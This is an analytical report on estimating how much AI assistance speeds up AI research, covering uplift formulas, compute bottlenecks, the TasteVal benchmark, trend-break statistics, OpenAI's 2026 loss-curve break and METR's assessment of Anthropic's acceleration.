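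## Calculating the pace of progress from researcher speed-up

If researcher uplift at an AI company reached 2, the company's pace of progress would not have doubled, because progress also depends on computing power. How much the uplift raises the pace depends on a few constants that nobody has measured well, so people who accept the same survey or trial results can still disagree widely about the pace.

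### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as far as the other parts allow. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Brooks's rule for software tools is the same formula with s set to infinity. If coding is half of a researcher's work, making it 100 times as fast makes the whole job 1.98 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the job would only be twice as fast.

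Like Brooks's rule, the law assumes a fixed mix of work. But the mix can change when code takes little effort to write, because researchers can try out an idea that they would once have spent an afternoon arguing about.

### From merged code to researcher uplift

Under Amdahl's assumptions, the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merge could not have grown eightfold. Even researchers who wrote code instantly would have only twice as much time for everything else, so they would need only twice as much code. Since the amount did grow eightfold, either extra code can partly replace other work, or the company merges a lot of code that it doesn't need.

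In a note from July 2026, Kwa starts from the first possibility and uses a Cobb-Douglas function, the standard economic formula for output that needs more than one input:

research value = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

β is the share of working time spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked. In this formula, 1% more code always adds β% to the value, so the best way to divide working time never changes. Researchers still spend half their time on other work and produce as much of it as before. Uplift is then 8^0.5 × 1^0.5, or about 2.83.

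Cobb-Douglas is the special case in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1. The general version is the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

research value = [β × code^ρ + (1 − β) × other work^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If AI makes coding g times as fast and researchers divide their time as well as they can, uplift U and the growth in code M are

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

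Nobody outside Anthropic knows g, but M is 8. For any given σ, Kwa can calculate the g that would produce eight times as much code, then use that g to calculate the uplift.

| σ | Speed-up of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

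The uplift hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other work. The growth in code is known, so changing that assumption changes the implied coding speed-up and the time spent coding in ways that largely offset each other. If code is a poor substitute, researchers shift time away from coding, so they could have produced eight times the code only if coding became enormously faster, which also freed many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of the day coding, and a modest speed-up is enough to explain the same output.

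This works so neatly only by coincidence, because the effects cancel almost exactly when code has grown by a factor of e² (about 7.4), which is close to 8. If code output had grown 64-fold, uplift would be 8 with σ at 1 but only 3.8 with σ at 0.5. Counts of merged code will therefore become a worse guide to uplift as they rise.

Kwa also uses the table to argue that σ is at least 0.5, since Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 17% of their time coding. But someone who trusts Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 or Demirer and colleagues' 0.25 could instead conclude that much of the new code adds little value.

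With β at 0.5, uplift falls below 2 only if useful code has grown less than fourfold, which would require half of Anthropic's output to be padding or unneeded work. AI does write longer code. In METR's first trial, the ten programmers whose code could be compared wrote 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines for tasks on which they could use AI. Kwa adjusts for this using a central figure of 1.83, described as sketchy, and also adjusts for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code. Together these adjustments lower the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08.

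Others at METR disagree with Kwa about how much one statistic can show. One colleague suggested that AI's code may be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it may have very little value. Researchers would then have roughly 2.5 times as much useful code as before, for an uplift of about 1.6. The result also depends on β. If coding took only a third of researchers' time before AI, eight times the code would give an uplift of 2, even if every line were useful.

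Kwa replies that output per contributor rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, and AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, so a change in style can't explain most of the rise. Kwa also points out that the calculation assumes AI helps only with code. If AI made the other work 1.3 times as productive, uplift would be 3.2 instead of 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and an uplift of 2 or a little more seems more likely than one well below 2. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how much time its researchers now spend coding, and by having a model strip the redundant lines from samples of old and new code.

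### From researcher uplift to faster progress

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's essay on Mythos, uses another Cobb-Douglas function for the next step:

pace of algorithmic research = researcher uplift^0.55 × compute^0.45

Compute here means the chips available for experiments. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. If compute stays fixed, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace takes an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, and increasing it tenfold takes 10^(1/0.55), or about 66.

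Greenblatt also considers labour exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible. Economists can estimate such exponents from budgets. If a company divides its spending well between staff and chips, an extra dollar buys as much progress on either, and each input's exponent equals its share of spending. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, arrive at 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70% of American research spending. AI companies spend far more on chips than most laboratories do, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models.

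Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs. The last two columns of the table assume that training runs keep growing at their old rate, so algorithmic progress has to speed up by more than the target for overall progress.

| Labour exponent | Uplift for 2× algorithmic research | Uplift for 10× algorithmic research | Uplift for 2× AI progress | Uplift for 10× AI progress |
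|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 27 | 3.7 | 46 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 66 | 5.3 | 130 |
| 1/3 | 8 | 1,000 | 16 | 3,000 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 2,200 | 21 | 7,400 |

A threshold such as Anthropic's refers to capabilities as a whole, so the figures for AI progress apply to it. The uplift needed to double the pace varies by a factor of about 6 depending on the exponent, and the uplift needed for a tenfold pace varies by a factor of about 160. Greenblatt trusts the formula only for changes of less than about 30-fold, so most of the uplifts given for a tenfold pace are outside the range for which anyone has defended it.

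Other forecasters think a doubling requires a larger uplift. Greenblatt understands the AI Futures Model, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, to require an uplift of about 8. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, and the company wrote that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Taken literally, that means an uplift of 40 and a labour exponent of about 0.25. Greenblatt is very sceptical of this, though the real requirement would be much lower if the fourfold gain reflected enthusiasm more than true uplift. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speed-up of engineering at 1.6 times and that of AI progress at only about 1.15 times.

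The AI assistants that speed up researchers also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants grew 100-fold in six months. If the assistants took a fifth of the chips away from experiments, the pace of progress would fall by about 10% under Greenblatt's formula.

Companies also keep buying chips. In Kwa's example, experimental compute grows eightfold in two years while uplift reaches 3.5. The formula then gives research 5.1 times as fast, with AI's help contributing a factor of 2 and the added chips a factor of 2.5. The actual acceleration would be smaller if ideas became harder to find during those two years.

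### Is compute a hard limit?

With Cobb-Douglas, enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of compute, but this isn't true if the two are harder to substitute for each other. The next table uses a CES function instead of Greenblatt's formula, with the same weights (0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute) and compute held fixed.

| σ between labour and compute | Uplift for 2× | Uplift for 10× | Fastest possible pace |
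|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 66 | No limit |
| 0.8 | 3.9 | 570 | 24× |
| 0.5 | 11 | Impossible | 2.2× |
| 0.3 | Impossible | Impossible | 1.4× |

A doubled pace is possible only if σ is above about 0.46, and a tenfold pace only if σ is above about 0.74. A small departure from Cobb-Douglas hardly matters for a doubling but makes a tenfold acceleration several times harder to reach.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company can easily replace labour with compute, it should shift strongly towards compute when chips get cheaper relative to wages. The four companies did, and the estimate was 2.58, which would mean no hard limit.

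Whitfill and Wu got a very different estimate of σ from the same data when they measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. Each such experiment became more expensive as models grew, even though computing became cheaper. This estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more experiments.

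Neither number is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company and year. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. They acknowledge that this assumption weakens the second estimate in particular, because it fixes the number of large experiments in advance.

The two models differ on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to doubt that they can. They found that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with scale, so a laboratory that tested both only on small models would have underestimated the transformer. One argument against a hard limit is that AI companies had perhaps a hundredth of today's compute a few years ago. If compute were a strict bottleneck now, it should have been a worse one then, and hiring more researchers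 should have been nearly useless. But researchers in those years were improving smaller models, which needed smaller experiments, so this argument is stronger against the first kind of limit than against the second.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that better algorithms would loosen the limit by reducing the compute that experiments need. That helps if researchers keep experimenting on models of the same ability, but companies usually use better algorithms to build stronger models, and experiments near the frontier then take as large a share of their chips as before.

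*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes the strictest compute limit on progress. Its model treats experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, so halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of time horizons, and making researchers more productive would have no effect. The model fits the steady past trends, but staff and compute both grew quickly in those years, so a model with both inputs could fit them too.

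### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

A researcher who picks better experiments learns more from the same chips. If AI improves that choice, it acts on the compute side of the formula, which faster coding does not affect. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) call skill at choosing experiments "experimental taste" and measured it in *TasteVal*.

Jaffe and Sherburn built eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. On each task, the AI under test could only describe experiments and interpret the results, while a separate coding model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100, a standard Nvidia chip for AI. The 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task. The best human attempt on each task served as the baseline. If the best human needs 40 hours to reach a score that the AI under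 test reaches in 20, the AI's multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 achieved an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it doubled every 14 months.

Measured by final scores against the experts' results at the end of the 40 hours, models doubled their performance every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration. This trend can differ from the trend in speed-up because scores usually rise slowly late in a run, so a model that ends up slightly ahead may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier. A laboratory that cares more about how good its best method is than how soon it finds it would notice less of a change.

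The tasks also leave out a good deal of research, because the problem was already chosen, a single chip was enough, and a clear score came back quickly. In versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method, the multipliers of two earlier Claude models roughly halved, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI's submissions by originality, and none contained a component that wasn't already in the literature. None of the human submissions did either, so the tasks may not reward that kind of originality. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best humans were better than the AI at telling a real improvement from random variation.

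Suppose the multiplier of 2.3 carried over to a frontier laboratory whose researchers choose experiments as well as the best experts in the study. In Greenblatt's formula, it would count as 2.3 times the compute and speed up algorithmic research by a factor of 2.3^0.45, or about 1.5. The confidence interval for this speed-up runs from 1.1 to 1.9. Combined with Kwa's uplift of 2.83, a taste multiplier of only 1.3 would be enough to double the pace of algorithmic research. This calculation would count some gains twice if the uplift figure already reflected AI's advice on experiments, but it mostly does not, because it is derived from merged code.

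### When feedback outruns diminishing returns

Whether better AI researchers would keep speeding up research depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

Forethought illustrates this with a fixed stock of chips on which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers need a month and a half, and if the number of papers required keeps growing by half each time, every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Mathematically, progress would become infinite after eight months,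 but physical limits would stop it sooner.

Forethought sums this up in a number r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research ever done on it. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. For image recognition, Forethought cites an estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. At 1.4 each doubling would take 82% as long as the last, and at 0.8 it would take 19% longer. Estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

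These estimates mostly count only researchers as effort, although compute grew in the same years. If research also needs compute, and compute stays fixed, r has to exceed 1 divided by the labour exponent. That threshold is 1.8 with Greenblatt's exponent, and slightly more than 1.4 even with an exponent of 0.7. The central estimate for image recognition would then be too low, unless new AI researchers were better as well as more numerous. Forethought expects them to be better, and considers gains in ability more important than gains in efficiency.

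The need for coordination may also limit how much adding AI researchers speeds up progress. In *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Epoch AI objects that standard models assume every doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. In practice, somebody has to divide the work into useful pieces and combine the results. Epoch AI still thinks an explosion is probable once AI automates research, but finds the usual evidence for it weaker than it looks.

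Until AI can do every research task, extra copies help only with the tasks it can already do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore distinguishes gains that let the same chips do more research from gains that shrink the set of tasks only humans can do. In its model the tasks are complements, so a laboratory with a vast number of AI researchers can still have to wait for humans to finish the tasks AI can't do.

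Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether the loop can now sustain itself without more staff or chips. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling the effort eventually doubles efficiency. They also estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort again, which requires each point to make research about 15% more productive. They put the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on reported gains among engineers. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research effort only by a factor of 1.5, so the loop fades. They call the calculation very rough and add that the gain per point has been rising.

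Their estimate leaves out better choices of experiments. On TasteVal, the taste multiplier has recently doubled with every 4.6 points on the same index, which is almost exactly the rate the loop needs. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that in a laboratory without human researchers, the two effects together would sustain the acceleration under most of Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions. If a third of the research budget still went to people, the two effects would sustain it only under the more favourable half of those assumptions, and under none of them once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's settings, the chance that better taste alone would make each doubling of research speed arrive faster than the last rose from 51% to 88%. They call these results naive extrapolations because the results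 depend on a trend from eight small tasks holding for research at a much larger scale.

A software feedback loop that is too weak to produce explosive growth on its own can still contribute to it alongside other loops. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of feedback: advances in one field of research help other fields, and a richer economy pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if all the loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors made growth explosive within six years. Bottlenecks did not change that result as long as automation spread to further tasks quickly enough. The simulation starts with software research already fully automated, so it does not predict when that will happen. The economic loop also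 takes time because it requires new factories and power stations.

A company could also double its pace of progress without a self-sustaining loop. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making code run faster on a chip. Some of these leave little room for further gains. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as fast. AI might double the pace by finding many such gains within a year, but progress would then depend again on the work that AI had not sped up.

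## Testing whether a trend has changed and why

Formulas like Greenblatt's predict how fast research should go at a given researcher uplift. To find out whether research has sped up, evaluators draw lines through the scores of successive models and check whether they get steeper. This is quick, but it can easily produce an apparent doubling from data in which the trend hasn't changed.

### One line or two

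The evaluator plots each model's score against its release date and fits a straight line,

score = a + b × t

where t is the time in years and b is the pace. The measure has to be one on which steady progress looks straight, such as a capability index or the logarithm of the time horizon. The usual method, least squares, picks the a and b that make the squared distances between the points and the line add up to as little as possible. Next, the evaluator picks a date, the *breakpoint*, and fits one line to the models before it and another to the models after it. The second slope divided by the first is the acceleration factor relative to the past rate.

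Two lines always fit at least as well as one, even if the pace never changed. As a commenter in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a discussion on LessWrong, points out, one can always use the extra freedom to hit the last point exactly. Statisticians therefore penalise extra parameters. A common formula is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

BIC = n ln(RSS / n) + k ln(n)

where n is the number of models, RSS is the sum of the squared distances and k is the number of parameters. The version with the lower BIC wins.

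The two lines can be fitted so that they meet at the breakpoint or so that the second can start higher. A single large advance can raise the scores of every later model without speeding up later progress, and forcing the lines to meet makes some of that jump look like a steeper slope. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) refitted the scores of Anthropic's models, allowing a jump, and found that the new slope was about 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one, compared with METR's 1.9.

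The pace may also have risen gradually, with no particular date at which to look for a cause. Epoch AI therefore compared eight shapes, from a straight line to a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. It fitted each shape to the early models only, measured how well the shape predicted the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the test. Predicting later results is a harder test than fitting known ones. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best on three of the four measures, but several curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

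Epoch AI also repeated the analysis with four ways of choosing the data, and the main conclusions held each time. One used only models that set a new record, and another used only the main numbered releases of three companies. The other two used the best score available on each day, which matters because releasing models more often can make a company's progress look faster.

### How a steady trend can appear to double

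Suppose capability rises by exactly 10 points a year and a laboratory releases a model every six months. The test is slightly inaccurate, so some models score above the true trend and others below it.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True capability | 100 | 105 | 110 | 115 | 120 | 125 | 130 | 135 |
| Measured score | 101 | 103 | 111 | 115 | 120 | 121 | 130 | 141 |

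The pace only appears to have doubled. A line through the first five scores rises by 10 points a year, and a line through the last three rises by 20. Most of the difference comes from model 8, which scored 6 points too high. The rest comes from starting the second line at model 6, which scored 4 points too low. If model 6 had scored 125, the second line would rise by 16 points a year.

BIC doesn't catch the mistake. It is about 19 for one line and 9 for two, even if the breakpoint counts as an extra parameter. Varying the analysis works better:

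| Analysis | Slope before | Slope after | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break after model 5 | 10 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Break after model 4 | 10 | 14.4 | 1.4 |
| Break after model 3 | 10 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Break after model 4, without model 8 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Break after model 5, with two later models that score 140 and 145 | 10 | 11.6 | 1.2 |

A real doubling would survive most of these changes. This one depends on a single model and a single date.

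Three models are too few to estimate a trend's slope precisely. The standard error of a slope is σ / √Σ(t − t̄)², where σ is the typical error in a score, t is a model's release date and t̄ is the average release date. If σ is 3 points, a slope from three models released six months apart has a standard error of 4.2 points a year. If the true pace were 10 points a year, a measured pace of 14 would be unsurprising. Seven models released six months apart, over three years, would reduce the standard error to 1.1 points a year.

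A similar doubt arose in early 2026, when METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, twice that of the previous leader, released only two months before. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, thought that this estimate had done much to create an impression of acceleration, but that it was so uncertain that the acceleration might have been a statistical artefact. The fast trend continued in METR's later measurements, with harder tasks and newer models, but nobody could have known that from the one estimate.

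### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models, a measure of how badly each base model predicts a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two lines to these results and found a breakpoint in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year before that date and by about 0.156 per year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The newer line falls by about 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

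The factor of seven is much less certain than the break. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR gives a range of four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The steeper line covers less than a year of releases.

The choice of baseline matters even more. The old slope is shallow because the figure barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Before that, it had dropped from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 0.91 for GPT-4 in March 2023, or by at least 0.06 a year. The fall in 2026 was at most two and a half times as fast as that. Two models make a poor baseline, but the comparison shows how much the factor of seven depends on the flat years in between.

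### What could have caused the break

AI help is the explanation that matters most for the thresholds. It may well have steepened the later part of the curve, but it can hardly have started the break. According to OpenAI's account of how its researchers use coding agents, the median researcher used them only modestly at the beginning of 2026, and agents worked fewer hours in total than the human staff until June. By mid-August, agents worked 3.1 days for every human working day. A large training run takes perhaps three or four months, so a model released in February would have begun training in the autumn of 2025, with methods that people had developed earlier still.

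OpenAI gives a similar explanation in a footnote to the published record, attributing the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute and less to automation. It adds that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. The company published no data to support this split. Still, Pachocki, who wrote the post, warns that AI could soon bring a burst of discoveries in pretraining, so he had good reason to mention a larger contribution from AI if there had been one.

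gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a fuller explanation without AI and criticises METR for leaving it out. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it produced a model known as Spud, which the company's co-founder Greg Brockman described as two years of research paying off at once. OpenAI could then apply the accumulated improvements to larger and larger training runs, because it had built up far more compute than its pretraining had been using. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, but considers it the explanation that any other has to beat.

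A delay of this kind can make steady research produce a sharp break in the trend. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model that scored about 0.76 in the autumn of 2026, log-perplexity fell by 0.15, an average of about 0.04 a year. If researchers made discoveries at an even pace but OpenAI used most of them only in 2026, the curve would be nearly flat and then steep, even though research had not sped up.

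The effects of more compute and better algorithms are hard to separate because some methods, such as the transformer, help more in larger training runs. A company that postponed its large runs would see only a small gain from such methods for years, then get the rest when it scaled up.

Better training data could also have contributed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of public methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. They warn that data quality may matter less for large models, so the ratio may not apply to OpenAI's models. But an improved dataset can lower log-perplexity all at once, especially if it contains more code like the code in the test.

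The last possible explanation is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised this concern about the curve's shape, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the curve. A more specific problem is that the scores may not have been corrected for GPT-4o's new tokens. If those tokens were 5% longer on this text, GPT-4o's score of 0.904 would correspond to about 0.86 with the old ones. Failing to correct for this would have hidden progress in 2024, made the old trend look too flat and exaggerated the acceleration, but it could not by itself have produced a steep fall two years later.

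Anthropic's loss curve is evidence that the change in trend isn't purely an artefact. After Kaplan published the curve in December, METR noted that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks the difference may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies use different test data, so the slopes aren't directly comparable, but one would expect this pattern if OpenAI had been catching up.

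The break in OpenAI's trend is therefore probably real, but it is poor evidence that AI made research seven times as fast. Delayed research and larger training runs better explain when the break happened, with AI contributing more as the year went on.

### Why capability indices did not break

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index, the MCI, shows a break in early 2026, though one might expect a similar change in what the finished models can do if OpenAI's base models suddenly improved several times faster. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested a reason on 5 December in a note titled "Possible explanation for trend break discrepancies". METR labels such notes as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports.

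According to Techkoll, the note distinguishes the base model's quality from the finished model's ability to use extra output tokens, for example to reason at length or correct its mistakes. Better use of output tokens can raise benchmark scores while log-perplexity hardly changes. The contribution of each factor has varied over time across OpenAI's models, and both indices let models use output tokens flexibly.

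Suppose an index gains 14 points a year, 1 from better pretraining and 13 from better use of output tokens. If the contribution from pretraining then rises to 7 points while the other falls to 7, the index still gains 14 points a year. The sevenfold rise in pretraining's contribution would appear as a large break in the log-perplexity trend but would not change the index's trend.

The first half of this explanation has good support. OpenAI's reasoning models improved greatly in the years when its log-perplexity was flat, and IT之家 reports the same pattern at Anthropic. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. It is less clear that gains from output tokens slowed in 2026 by just enough to keep the total steady. dprkay suggests that capability indices may instead tend to form straight lines because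 people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models. An evaluator could test METR's explanation by giving old and new models the same small allowance of output tokens. If METR is right, a break in the trend should then appear.

For a threshold that refers to capabilities as a whole, such as Anthropic's, the steeper loss curve counts as a doubling only if the finished models also improve twice as fast.

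### A checklist for attribution

Once an evaluator is confident that a trend has changed, these checks help to decide whether AI was responsible:

- Find out whether compute grew faster after the break than before it. If compute tripled every year throughout, its growth is already part of the old slope and can't explain the new one. Training runs and experiments need separate figures, because a company can enlarge one without the other. It also helps to compare models of similar size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks that AI companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, so scale changes little between measurements. An outsider who compares models released years apart has no such protection.

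- Do the same for staff. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows 1.5-fold to twofold a year. With Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55, a laboratory that suddenly doubled its research staff would speed up algorithmic research by about 46% without any help from AI, once the new people had settled in.

- Compare the date of the break with the dates on which AI use rose, and allow for the time between a discovery and a finished model. For pretraining, dprkay puts this delay at three to six months. OpenAI's agents began to work more hours than its staff after June 2026, so the effect on new base models should appear in the last months of 2026 at the earliest. Evaluators should write down the expected date before they look at the curve, since it is easy to find a suitable lag afterwards.

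- Look at companies or teams that used less AI. If they sped up just as much at the same time, something else is probably responsible, unless they had copied the discoveries of the teams that used more. Comparing companies can also reveal a cause that reached them at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the Epoch Capabilities Index became about twice as steep for OpenAI's models in 2024, but for Anthropic's only in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain the first break. Large-scale reinforcement learning could explain both if Anthropic adopted it later, whereas help from coding agents can explain only the second.

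- Wait to see whether the acceleration lasts. A backlog of old discoveries runs out, and a company can use its idle chips only once, but help from AI should continue and probably grow. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI would get from a log-perplexity of 0.76 to 0.69 in about five months, while at the earlier rate it would need more than three years. Reaching 0.69 by the middle of 2027 would make a one-off catch-up less likely. It would still leave the possibility that OpenAI had kept up the pace by buying more compute, so the evaluator would have to check the growth of compute again for the new period.

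## Whether AI doubled the pace of development at Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic is the only AI company that has let an outside evaluator run many of these checks on its internal data. METR spent eleven weeks there in 2026 and concluded on 5 November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold for a doubling, but it based this on expected rather than observed progress.

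### Just under a factor of two

In April, Anthropic judged that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the fourfold gain that staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview scored well above the earlier trend on the AECI, but one model isn't enough to establish a new trend, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored in line with the earlier one. Mythos Preview may also have been unusually large, which could have raised its score without any change in the speed of research.

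By August, it was harder to judge whether AI had doubled Anthropic's pace of development. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), an article on the company's second risk report of the year, says Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products. The company said that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before because its best task-based tests had become too easy for the latest models.

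METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less definite. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That criticism seems fair, because nobody can measure the pace of AI research to within 2%, and someone reading only the public wording could have imagined a factor of 1.3. For comparison, Kwa's researcher uplift of about 2.5 for April to June would make overall progress about 1.4 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula.

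In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

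### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's main assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use AI models for free, mostly to analyse data.

According to METR's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, the information it could see included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the growth of training compute, records of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. METR also conducted about 15 interviews, which excluded some sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information altogether. The two Anthropic employees whom METR considered the best informed about measuring acceleration collected data for it, ran analyses and commented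 on its work. This must have helped METR avoid misreading the data, but it also made the assessment less independent of the company's own view.

The central measurement compares how fast Anthropic's models climbed the AECI before and after October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a factor of 1.9, but other analyses of the index give quite different results:

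| Analysis | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| METR's main fit, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier fit, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| dprkay's fit, which allows a one-time jump | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

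If we treat the 95% interval as a spread of likely values, there is about a 40% chance that the true factor is above 2. This estimate covers only the uncertainty within one fit. The choice of analysis matters more, since a factor of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

METR offers two explanations for why its figure drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make 1.9 too high, or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low. Bot Mutiny reports both explanations but does not say that METR chose between them.

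The timing of the acceleration somewhat supports the first explanation. Epoch AI found that the field as a whole sped up in 2024, but in nostalgebraist's comparison Anthropic sped up only in late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have spent part of the past year catching up with methods its competitors already used. METR lists an unusually low growth rate between 2023 and 2025 as a reason it might have overestimated the acceleration.

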